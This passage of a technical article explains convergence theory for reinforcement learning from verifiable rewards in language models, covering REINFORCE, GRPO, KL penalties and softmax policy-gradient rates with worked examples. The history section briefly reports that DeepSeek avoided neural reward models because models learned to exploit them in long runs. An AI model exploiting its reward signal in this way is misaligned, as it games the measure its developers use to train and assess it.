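# Convergence theory for reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards in language models

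## Learning from answers that can be checked

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model gets a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and writes several answers. The program, called the checker, marks each answer right or wrong, and the training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write the answers that passed. Someone has to supply the correct final answer or a set of tests, but not a worked solution.

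Convergence theory for RLVR is the mathematical study of whether this loop raises the share of right answers to the best level the model could reach or stalls below it, and how many answers the model must write along the way. Most of the theorems concern models far simpler than a working language model, and much of what they prove depends on how often the model succeeded before training began.

### Policy, checker and expected reward

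A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$, it draws the first token of its response at random from a probability distribution over the vocabulary. It then draws the next token from a distribution that depends on everything so far, and goes on until it draws a special token that ends the response. Models that work this way are called autoregressive. The probability of a whole response $y$ with $N$ tokens is a product:

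$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, reinforcement learning's term for a rule that picks actions. Each factor comes from a softmax. The network computes one real number per token, called its logit, then exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by the sum of them all to get probabilities.

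The checker is a function $r(x,y)$ that equals 1 if the response $y$ to the prompt $x$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguishes checkers that compare an answer with a reference answer, checkers that execute generated code, and checkers that test a constraint on the form of the output. For mathematics, the comparison usually covers only the final answer, so a response with bad reasoning but the right final answer still gets a 1.

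The success probability on a prompt is the chance that one sampled response passes, $p(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]$. RLVR tries to maximise its average over prompts:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_x\,[\,p(x)\,]$$

Two prompts with success probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 have the same average $J$ as two prompts at 0.5, but policy gradient makes much faster progress on the second pair, as the worked example below shows.

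### REINFORCE and baselines

To raise $J$ by gradient ascent one needs its gradient, and the checker is an ordinary program with no derivative to offer. The way around this is to differentiate the probabilities and leave the rewards alone. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ (the log-derivative trick),

$$\nabla p(x)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

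The last expression is an average over the model's own responses, so it can be estimated by sampling. REINFORCE (Williams, 1992) does this by drawing some responses, multiplying each one's score, $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, by its reward, and taking the mean. With 0/1 rewards, wrong responses add nothing to the sum. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, describe this as a weakness because the estimate has high variance and makes no use of the wrong responses.

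The usual remedy is to subtract a number $b$, the baseline, from each reward. This does not change the expected gradient, because probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla\Big(\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big)=b\,\nabla 1=0$$

The argument holds if $b$ depends on the prompt, but not if it depends on the response whose reward it reduces. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) meets this condition by sampling several responses to a prompt and using, for each one, the mean reward of the others. The mean of the whole group breaks the condition because it includes the response's own reward, but in a group of $G$ responses this only multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$, without changing its direction.

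### GRPO and the KL penalty

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the default algorithm for this kind of training, gets its baseline from a second neural network that learns to predict reward. That network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, dropped it and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples $G$ responses to one prompt and gives response $i$ the advantage

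$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of the group's $G$ rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Suppose 4 responses out of 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the step. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Because the advantages depend on comparison within the group, practitioners often sample many more responses per prompt than they would for PPO, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per prompt.

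Unlike subtracting the mean, dividing by the standard deviation changes the expected gradient, so GRPO's estimate of $\nabla p(x)$ is biased, as Thrampoulidis and colleagues show. The section on step size and log-odds covers the consequences.

Many RLVR runs also charge the model for moving away from where it started. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the reference policy, usually the base model, the objective becomes

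$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta)-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The effect of the coefficient $\beta$ depends on the size of the reward. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and used $\beta=0.05$ for its smaller final model. Dividing the objective by 10 shows that this is equivalent to a 0/1 reward with $\beta=0.005$. A positive $\beta$ also changes what training converges to, as a later section explains.

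GRPO as people run it has one more part. The responses in a batch come from a policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ that may be a few updates out of date, so the algorithm weights each advantage by the ratio $\rho_i=\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)$ and limits how far the ratio can matter. Written for whole responses, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_iA_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

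where the function clip forces $\rho_i$ into the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$. *DeepSeekMath* applies the same formula token by token and divides by the response's length. Theorists tend to leave the clipping out. That is less of a stretch than it looks, at least for one famous run: *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's account of its reasoning models, gives $\epsilon=10$ for the first reinforcement stage of the model R1, so that a ratio had to reach 11 before clipping took hold.

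### One action or many

There are two standard ways to formulate language model training as a reinforcement learning problem. One is a contextual bandit, which treats the whole response as a single action. The model receives a prompt, picks one of all possible responses, and gets a reward, which ends the episode. The other treats every token as an action and the text so far as the state, so each response is a sequence of decisions with a reward only at the end.

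For a reward on the finished response the two descriptions have the same objective and the same exact gradient, because the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Different assumptions look natural in the bandit and token-level formulations. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, prove their results in both. Their bandit version assumes that the norm of a whole response's score never exceeds a constant $G_o$, so the theorem does not depend on response length. But if each token can contribute up to $G_p$, the score of a $T$-token response can have a norm as large as $T\,G_p$, and $T$ may be in the tens of thousands. The token-level version includes $T$ explicitly and permits only smaller step sizes for longer responses.

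The bandit view has its own difficulty, which is that there are too many actions. With $k$ tokens in the vocabulary and responses of length $N$, there are $k^N$ actions, so even ten tokens and length ten give ten billion. A bound that grows with the number of actions is then useless. The bound has to depend on something else, which is why the base model becomes so important later.

Ahmadian and colleagues found experimentally that treating the full response as one action preserved performance and simplified training, although their rewards came from models of human preference rather than from checkers. The token view becomes necessary when some reward arrives before the response ends. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) constructs a problem in which token-level rewards sharply reduce the number of samples a learner needs. A later section returns to rewards of this kind.

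### What a convergence guarantee has to state

To use a convergence theorem, a reader needs to know what converges, to what limit, and how fast. The theorem may concern the success probability on one prompt, the average $J$, the parameters, or only the size of the gradient. The limit matters because a quantity can reliably settle at a bad value. The theorem may bound the shortfall after $k$ steps by a constant over $k$, or it may be asymptotic and give no rate. It also helps to know which model the theorem describes, because some guarantees cover an average of the parameters over the run, or the parameters at a randomly chosen step, and not the final model.

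The amount of training needs the most care, because RLVR has four measures of it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from its base model by reinforcement learning alone, gives a rough idea of their sizes. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the run took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, and went through its question set 1.6 times. That makes 332,800 questions, counting repeats, and about 5.3 million responses.

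| Cost | What it counts | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | updates of the parameters | 10,400 |
| Prompts | questions drawn, with repeats | 332,800 (about 208,000 distinct) |
| Sampled responses | complete answers generated | about 5.3 million |
| Reward queries | calls to the checker, one per response | about 5.3 million |

A theorem that bounds only the number of gradient steps, the first row of the table, leaves out nearly all the work of training. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, count iterations on the assumption that each step uses the exact gradient, which for a language model is a sum over every possible response. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, consider reward queries as well as gradient steps, which is closer to measuring the work a training run requires. The numbers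 of responses and queries in the last two rows of the table are equal only because DeepSeek's checker was run once on each finished answer. If a checker is run on every partial answer, there are more queries than responses.

Let $J^*$ be the highest expected reward that any setting of the parameters can achieve or approach. Global convergence means that $J(\theta_k)$ approaches $J^*$ as the number of steps $k$ grows, while a stationarity guarantee means only that $\|\nabla J(\theta_k)\|$ becomes small. Policy gradient usually comes with only a stationarity guarantee, because $J$ is not a concave function of the parameters and general optimization theory offers nothing stronger in that case. Extending this to global convergence requires showing that $J$ has no suboptimal stationary points. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) identifies structural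 conditions under which this holds for several classic control problems. For RLVR, Suk and Duan observe that earlier convergence analyses bounded the norm of the gradient, which is a weaker result than a bound on the reward.

### Two responses, one of them correct

The smallest possible RLVR problem shows how much less. There is one prompt and there are two responses, a correct one with logit $a$ and a wrong one with logit $b$. The success probability is

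$$p=\frac{e^a}{e^a+e^b},\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p}=a-b.$$

Differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial a}=p(1-p),\qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial b}=-p(1-p).$$

REINFORCE gives the same result. The model draws the correct response with probability $p$, and the score of that response with respect to $a$ is $1-p$. The wrong response gets zero reward, so the expected gradient is $p(1-p)$.

At $p=0.5$ each derivative has size 0.25. At $p=0.999$ the size is 0.000999, which is what one would hope for, as there is almost nothing left to learn. At $p=0.001$ it is 0.000999 again. The model fails 999 times in 1,000, and its gradient is exactly as small as that of a model that has all but mastered the task. One step with a learning rate of 1 takes $p$ from 0.001 to about 0.001002. A theorem promising a gradient norm below 0.002 would cover both models and could not tell them apart. (For finite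 logits the gradient is never exactly zero, so exact gradient ascent does escape in the end. How long that takes is a matter for the next section.)

Training the same model on a correct response gives a large gradient, so low reward does not explain the small one. When the objective is the log-probability of that response, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $1-p$. At $p=0.001$ this is 0.999, a thousand times larger.

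The same toy example shows that the mean reward is not always a good baseline. Suppose we estimate the derivative with respect to $a$ from a single draw, with baseline $c$. A correct response gives $(1-c)(1-p)$ and a wrong one gives $cp$. If $c=1-p$, both equal $p(1-p)$, so every draw gives the exact derivative. If $c$ is the mean reward, $p$, then at $p=0.9$ the two values are 0.01 and 0.81. Their average is still 0.09, but the variance is about 0.058, compared with 0.0009 with no baseline. A baseline leaves the expectation unchanged, but whether it lowers the variance depends on the problem and on the baseline.

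The same effect occurs in real models, which have more than two possible responses. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the size of the expected gradient on a prompt is at most a constant times $\sigma^{2/3}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward on that prompt. The constant grows with response length and with how sensitive the network's logits are to its parameters. For a 0/1 reward, $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the bound goes to zero as the probability $p$ of a correct response approaches 0 or 1, though more slowly than in the two-response example.

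The same paper also reports experiments on this effect with the older language models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the seven text-generation datasets in a standard benchmark, a considerable number of prompts had poor average reward and almost no variation in it, and reinforcement learning barely improved the reward on those prompts. Optimizers that rescale the gradient did not help, because they rescale the whole batch's gradient and the stuck prompts still contribute a negligible part of it. A little supervised training beforehand did help. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them. The rewards in these experiments were mostly not 0/1, but the theorem also covers such rewards.

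### History, and use in 2026

Lambert and colleagues introduced the term RLVR in November 2024, describing it as a simplified form of earlier methods in which models learned from their own successful reasoning or from the results of running code. They used it, with PPO as the algorithm, as the last stage of training for Tülu 3, a family of open models. About half of the 29,946 prompts were school and competition mathematics, and the rest were instructions with constraints that a program could test. Scores rose on all three targeted benchmarks. When they started from a weaker model, it reached the same reward on the training prompts but moved further from its starting point and usually did worse on test problems.

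GRPO dates from February 2024, when *DeepSeekMath* used it with a learned reward model. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* made the combination of GRPO and rule-based checking famous. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long runs. Its reward added a score for a correct answer to an equally weighted score for correct format. Over the run, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in alternating supervised and reinforcement learning stages, partly because R1-Zero's writing was hard to read and mixed languages.

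GRPO is a standard choice for RLVR in the 2026 research literature, though the name now covers several variants. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines it with a 0/1 reward for answer equivalence and a KL coefficient that may be zero. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to call software tools while solving mathematics problems, omits the KL term. Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation and by response length. *OR Else* (2026) keeps the group advantages but replaces the clipped loss.

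## When softmax policy gradient reaches the optimum

On the two-response problem, exact gradient ascent brings $p$ to 1 in the limit, however low it starts. The classical theory extends this result to any finite number of responses and to problems with many states. It assumes exact gradients and a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate logit for every response (or for every action in every state). A later section adds sampling noise. Rewards can take any value from 0 to 1, and much of the difficulty comes from rewards strictly between 0 and 1.

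Take one prompt with $K$ possible responses, where response $y$ has logit $\theta_y$ and reward $r(y)$. The expected reward is $J=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_y}=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-J\big).$$

Gradient ascent raises the logits of responses whose reward is above the current average and lowers the logits of those below it. Each logit's gradient has a factor of $\pi(y)$, so the logit of a rare response moves slowly even if that response is the best one.

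### Convergence without a rate

Agarwal and colleagues proved that softmax policy gradient converges to the global optimum in a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions. In this model, an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and a reward that arrives $k$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma<1$ is the discount factor. If the learning rate is at most $(1-\gamma)^3/8$ and each state has a positive chance of being the starting state in training, the expected return from every state approaches its maximum.

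For a single prompt, the proof is by contradiction. $J$ never decreases, so it approaches some limit $J_\infty$ and the gradient goes to zero. Suppose $J_\infty$ is below the best reward. Since the gradient vanishes, the probability of every response whose reward differs from $J_\infty$ must go to zero. Responses with rewards above $J_\infty$ always do better than the average, so their logits only rise, and their probabilities can go to zero only if some other logit goes to infinity. The components of the gradient add up to zero, which keeps the sum of the logits constant, so some logit must also go to minus infinity. Only responses with rewards below $J_\infty$ have logits that can fall, and these logits fall at comparable rates, so they all go to minus infinity together. Eventually the responses above $J_\infty$ outweigh those below it, which puts $J$ above $J_\infty$. This is impossible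 because $J$ approaches $J_\infty$ from below, so $J_\infty$ must equal the best reward.

This argument does not bound how long convergence takes. Agarwal and colleagues left the rate open and conjectured that the time grows exponentially with quantities such as the number of states.

In the token-level description of a language model, the states are partial responses. RLVR starts every response at the prompt, so it does not meet the condition on starting states, and the theorem does not apply. It does cover the bandit description, where the prompt is the only state.

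### The 1/t rate

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved the missing convergence rate in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. Their proof for a single state combines a bound on curvature, a lower bound on the gradient, and a guarantee that the probability of the best response stays above a positive constant.

The objective $J$ is not concave in the logits, even with three responses. Let the rewards be 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. With all logits at zero, $J$ is 0.6667. With logits $\ln 9$, $\ln 16$ and $\ln 25$, the probabilities are 0.18, 0.32 and 0.50, and $J$ is 0.518. At the midpoint between the two sets of logits, $J$ is 0.5917, which is below the average of the two values, 0.5923. A concave function's value at the midpoint is at least the average of its values at the endpoints.

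Mei and colleagues show that $J$ is still smooth, with a second derivative of at most $5/2$ in absolute value in any direction. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore improves $J$ by at least $\eta\|\nabla J\|^2-\tfrac54\eta^2\|\nabla J\|^2$. With $\eta=2/5$, which they use throughout, each step improves $J$ by at least $\tfrac15\|\nabla J\|^2$.

Smoothness guarantees progress only while the gradient is large. Let $y^*$ be the best response, for now the only one with the highest reward, and let $\delta=r(y^*)-J$ be the shortfall. The component of the gradient that belongs to $y^*$ is exactly $\pi(y^*)\,\delta$, and a vector is at least as long as any of its components, so

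$$\|\nabla J\|\ \ge\ \pi(y^*)\,\delta .$$

This is a Łojasiewicz inequality, a lower bound on the gradient norm that grows with the objective's distance from its maximum. Mei and colleagues call it non-uniform because its strength depends on the current policy. In the two-response problem at $p=0.001$, it guarantees a gradient norm of at least 0.000999, and the true norm is only $\sqrt2$ times that.

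Now let $c$ be the lowest value that $\pi(y^*)$ takes during the whole run. Putting the two bounds together gives

$$\delta_{t+1}\le\delta_t-\frac{c^2}{5}\,\delta_t^2,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \frac1{\delta_{t+1}}\ge\frac1{\delta_t}+\frac{c^2}{5}.$$

The reciprocal of the shortfall grows by at least $c^2/5$ at every step. Since $\delta_1\le1$, it follows that

$$\delta_t\le\frac{5}{c^2\,t}.$$

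(The paper's main theorem prints this as $1/(c^2t)$, but its proof gives the factor 5.)

The bound is worthless if $c$ is zero. Here Mei and colleagues use the asymptotic theorem: $\pi(y^*)$ is positive at every step and approaches 1, so it cannot come arbitrarily close to zero along the way. They also describe a region that gradient ascent never leaves once it has entered, and inside which $\pi(y^*)$ only rises. The region contains every policy under which $y^*$ is at least as likely as each other response. A uniform start is therefore inside it from the first step, which gives $c=1/K$ and

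$$\delta_t\le\frac{5K^2}{t}.$$

For three responses this is $45/t$, so 4,500 steps are enough for a shortfall of 0.01.

The dependence on $t$ cannot improve. With $\Delta$ for the gap between the best and the second-best reward, Mei and colleagues prove that for large enough $t$ and any learning rates up to 1,

$$\delta_t\ge\frac{\Delta^2}{6t}.$$

The optimal policy puts all probability on $y^*$, which requires infinite logits, and the gradient shrinks as the policy approaches it. For rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and a uniform starting policy, the constant in the upper convergence bound is 27,000 times the constant in the lower bound.

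### A good start and a bad one

When the initial policy is not uniform, $c$ depends on the whole path of the run. Mei and colleagues show how much this matters by running gradient ascent on the same three rewards from two policies that look almost alike.

| | Good start | Bad start |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the 1.0 response | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Probability of the 0.9 response | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Probability of the 0.1 response | 0.94 | 0.94 |
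| Initial rate of change, logit of the 1.0 response | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| Initial rate of change, logit of the 0.9 response | 0.007 | 0.038 |
| Outcome | close to optimal after 100 steps | over 7,000 steps to leave the suboptimal corner |

The average reward at the bad start is 0.149. Rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 are both well above that, and the 0.9 response gains probability faster because it is more common. It soon takes nearly all the probability and raises the average to about 0.9. The best response's reward then exceeds the average by only 0.1, and the response has become rare. Its gradient is the product of that small difference and its small probability, and for part of the run its probability falls. With these rewards, its probability can no longer fall once it is at least four times as likely as the 0.1 response.

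Expected reward rises throughout, quickly up to about 0.9 and then very slowly. From the reward curve alone, the long, nearly flat stretch after 0.9 looks like convergence.

### Entropy regularisation

A common remedy is to reward the policy for staying random. Entropy, $-\sum_y\pi(y)\log\pi(y)$, is largest for the uniform distribution and zero for a deterministic one. Adding it to the objective with a weight $\tau$ moves the optimum to

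$$\pi_\tau^*(y)\propto e^{r(y)/\tau},$$

where all logits are finite. Mei and colleagues prove that gradient ascent then converges linearly, meaning that the shortfall in the regularised objective shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-Ct}$ for some positive $C$. Each step multiplies the distance between the current logits and the optimal ones (ignoring a constant added to all of them) by at most $1-\tau\eta\min_y\pi(y)$. The entropy term also keeps every probability away from zero, so this factor stays below 1 by a fixed margin.

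How fixed, though? The paper gives an explicit lower bound on the smallest probability:

$$\frac1K\exp\!\Big(-\frac1\tau-4\Big(\|\theta_1\|_\infty+\frac1\tau\Big)\sqrt K\Big),$$

where $\theta_1$ is the vector of initial logits. For three responses, zero initial logits and $\tau=0.1$, this is about $10^{-35}$. Even with the largest learning rate the theorem allows, the guaranteed error takes roughly $3\times10^{34}$ steps to halve. Actual runs are far faster, but the word "linear" alone is no promise of practical speed.

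The regularised optimum is also biased. With $\tau=0.1$ and rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the best response has probability 0.73 and the average reward is 0.973. The bias can be much worse when there are many possible responses. Suppose one response out of $10^{10}$ is correct and has reward 1, while the rest have reward 0. At $\tau=0.1$, the optimum makes the correct response $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$ times as likely as any wrong one, but its probability is still only about two in a million. Mei and colleagues suggest switching off the entropy term after a first phase. This removes the dependence on a bad start, but the length of the first phase grows exponentially in $1/\tau$. RLVR typically penalises distance from the base model instead of distance from the uniform distribution, which changes the optimum in a different way, as a later section shows.

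### Problems with many states

Mei and colleagues extend the $1/t$ rate to Markov decision processes under the same condition on starting states. The bound again contains $1/c^2$, but $c$ is now the lowest probability of the best action in any state at any time. They prove only that $c$ is positive.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show that it can be hopelessly small. For any discount factor above 0.96 and any sufficiently large number of states $|\mathcal S|$, they construct a problem on which softmax policy gradient needs at least

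$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The conditions are otherwise friendly. Gradients are exact, the initial policy is uniform, training starts equally often in every state, and no state has more than three actions.

The construction is a chain of key states, each with many auxiliary states attached. The first two key states each take at least about $|\mathcal S|/\eta$ steps to learn. Each later key state takes at least about as many steps as the key state two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if the first takes $10^6$ steps, the third takes at least $10^9$, the fifth more than $10^{13}$ and the seventh more than $10^{20}$. The delay comes from credit assignment, because the best action in one state depends on what the policy does in others. Until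 those other states are learned, the gradient can push probability away from the action that will be best once they are.

Li and colleagues' result applies to one algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to undo the effect of small probabilities, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ steps, regardless of the number of states and actions. They also prove a polynomial bound for plain gradient ascent with a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability goes to zero. Li and colleagues also don't model text generation. Their setting allows rewards from −1 to 1 at any step, and their theorem leaves open whether a single 0/1 reward at the end of a response can produce the same cascade.

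A simpler chain problem by Agarwal and colleagues is closer to RLVR. The only reward lies at the far end of a chain of $H+2$ states, and in every state the policy picks the useful one of four actions with probability below 1/4. For $H=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=H/(H+1)$, they show that the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives both have norms below $10^{-119}$, while the policy's return is at least 125 below the best. Because the second derivatives are also tiny, methods that use curvature to escape flat regions do not help. The gradient is small because the policy hardly ever reaches the reward, not because of the softmax, since the parameters in this example are the probabilities themselves. A language model faces much the same problem when it has to get a thousand tokens right before the checker accepts anything.

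### Policies with shared parameters

A language model has no separate logit for each response. The smallest step towards a realistic model is a log-linear policy, which describes each state $s$ and action $a$ by a vector of features $g(s,a)$ and sets

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\propto e^{\langle\theta,\,g(s,a)\rangle}.$$

Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, study policies in which changing one parameter changes the probabilities of many actions in many states. They prove linear convergence for these policies with entropy regularisation, even when states and actions are continuous. Their proof assumes exact gradients and applies to gradient flow, the limit of gradient ascent as the step size goes to zero.

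The tabular proof bounds each action's probability separately in each state, which doesn't work when the states share parameters. Chen and colleagues instead track the size of the parameter vector. Under their conditions on the features, the regularisation term goes to infinity whenever the parameters do. Gradient flow always improves the regularised objective, so the parameters stay in a bounded region. In that region, a Łojasiewicz-type inequality holds with a constant bounded away from zero, though the constant still depends on the initialisation. Trigonometric features and Bernstein polynomials meet the conditions, but the piecewise-linear "hat" functions commonly used in numerical analysis do not.

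Realisability is the demanding assumption. For every policy, some linear function of the features must equal the regularised long-run value of each action, up to a constant for each state. In the bandit description of RLVR, where an episode ends after one action, that value is just the reward, so a linear function of the features must equal the checker's reward for every response, up to a constant for each prompt. Such features would already encode which responses are correct, and training would only have to find the right direction for the weights. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Lin and others that replaces realisability with conditions on the ordering of rewards, but so far only for bandits with finitely many actions.

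### Rewards of 0 and 1

With a checker that returns only 0 or 1, the single-prompt theory becomes much simpler. The expected reward is now $p$. Under gradient flow, each logit moves at the rate $\pi(y)(r(y)-p)$, and $p$ rises at a rate equal to the squared length of its own gradient:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\sum_y\pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-p\big)^2=(1-p)^2\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y)^2+p^2\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\pi(y)^2 .$$

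One unit of time corresponds to one gradient step with a learning rate of 1, or 2.5 steps with Mei's learning rate of 2/5.

With one correct and one wrong response, the sums are $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

Integrating gives the time needed to get from $p_0$ to one half:

$$T=\frac12\left[\frac1{p_0}-\frac1{1-p_0}+2\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right].$$

For $p_0=0.01$ this time is about 54, and for $p_0=0.0001$ it is about 5,009. When $p_0$ is small, the term $1/p_0$ dominates, so a model that starts with a hundredth of the success rate takes nearly a hundred times as long to reach 0.5. The equation is symmetric in $p$ and $1-p$, so going from 0.5 to 0.99 takes another 54 units.

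No other arrangement of responses is faster. For a given $p$, the sum of squares over the correct responses is largest when a single one has all of $p$, and the same goes for the wrong ones. The two-response time is therefore a lower limit for every tabular policy that starts from $p_0$. Spreading the probability over more responses slows learning down. If $M$ correct responses share $p$ equally and $N$ wrong ones share the rest, then

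$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p^2(1-p)^2\left(\frac1M+\frac1N\right).$$

| $p_0$ | One correct, one wrong | One correct, very many wrong | 1,000 correct, very many wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 13 | 13,000 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 108 | 108,000 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 1,013 | 1.01 million |
| 0.0001 | 5,009 | 10,017 | 10.0 million |

*Time for $p$ to reach 0.5 under gradient flow, with equal probabilities within the correct and the wrong responses.*

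Adding correct responses multiplies the learning time, while adding wrong ones at most doubles it. Having more correct responses slows learning because a tabular policy learns nothing about one from another, so the growth of each one's logit depends on that response's own small share of the probability.

Training also shifts probability among the correct responses. The gap between the logits of two correct responses $y$ and $y'$ changes at the rate $(\pi(y)-\pi(y'))(1-p)$, so it widens in favor of the likelier one as long as $p<1$. Near the end, $1-p$ shrinks only like $1/t$, and the sum of such terms diverges, so the likeliest correct response's lead over each of the others grows without limit. Barring ties, the policy therefore converges to giving all its probability to the correct response that was likeliest at the start, though this may take extremely long.

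### What binary rewards fix, and what they leave

Binary rewards remove the trap in the three-response example, where the run stalled near 0.9 because the policy could concentrate on a response with a reward of 0.9. Now every response has either the highest possible reward or the lowest. This also replaces the long argument by contradiction with a short one. The gradient can vanish in the limit only if $p$ goes to 0 or 1, and since $p$ starts above 0 and never falls, it must go to 1.

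The unknown constant $c$ disappears as well. When several responses tie for best, Mei and colleagues replace $\pi(y^*)$ in their inequality by the total probability of the best responses, divided by the square root of their number. For binary rewards that total is $p$, which is never below $p_0$. Their proof then gives

$$1-p_t\le\frac{5M}{p_0^2\,t},$$

where $M$ is the number of correct responses. Everything in this bound is fixed before training starts.

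The convergence time still depends on the starting point. At $p_0=10^{-10}$, reaching 0.5 takes at least about five billion time units. A larger learning rate shortens this, as do updates that divide the gradient by a measure of its size, which the next section covers.

The number of responses also remains a problem. With the ten billion responses of the earlier ten-token example, $5K^2/t$ falls below 1 only after $5\times10^{20}$ steps, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole run took 10,400. Using $p_0$ in place of $1/K$ helps less than hoped, because $M$ also becomes very large. For example, a solution with 100 places where either of two wordings would do has $2^{100}$ correct versions.

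By the exact equation, $p$ rises at a rate no greater than the probability of the most likely response, because $\sum_y\pi(y)^2$ is at most that probability. A 1,000-token response whose tokens each have probability 0.8 has a total probability of about $10^{-97}$. If no response is more likely than that, a tabular policy needs more than $10^{94}$ units of time to raise $p$ by 0.01. Yet R1-Zero's accuracy on competition problems rose about fivefold over its 10,400 training steps. Shared parameters made that possible, because raising the probability of one correct solution also raises the probability of many similar ones. A useful theory therefore needs to assume some structure across responses, as the linear autoregressive models in the section on sample complexity do.

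Sharing parameters across prompts can bring the plateaus back. Suppose a policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and two equally frequent prompts, each with one correct and one wrong response. Let the success probabilities be $\sigma(10\theta)$ and $\sigma(-\theta)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The highest average success probability $J$ is about 0.69, at $\theta\approx0.37$, where the policy nearly always solves the first prompt and solves the second about 41% of the time. But if training starts from $\theta=-1$, the first prompt has a success probability of 0.00005 and almost no gradient. The second prompt's gradient pushes $\theta$ further down, and $J$ climbs steadily from 0.37 towards 0.5 without ever reaching it. Although each reward is 0 or 1, the average over prompts can lie in between, and gradient ascent on that average can lead to a policy that solves one prompt and fails the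 other.

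## Step size, response length and the log-odds of success

Plain gradient ascent starts slowly from a low success probability because each step gets shorter as the gradient shrinks. Suk and Duan treat the direction of a step and its length separately, and work out how long a step can safely be. They write an update as

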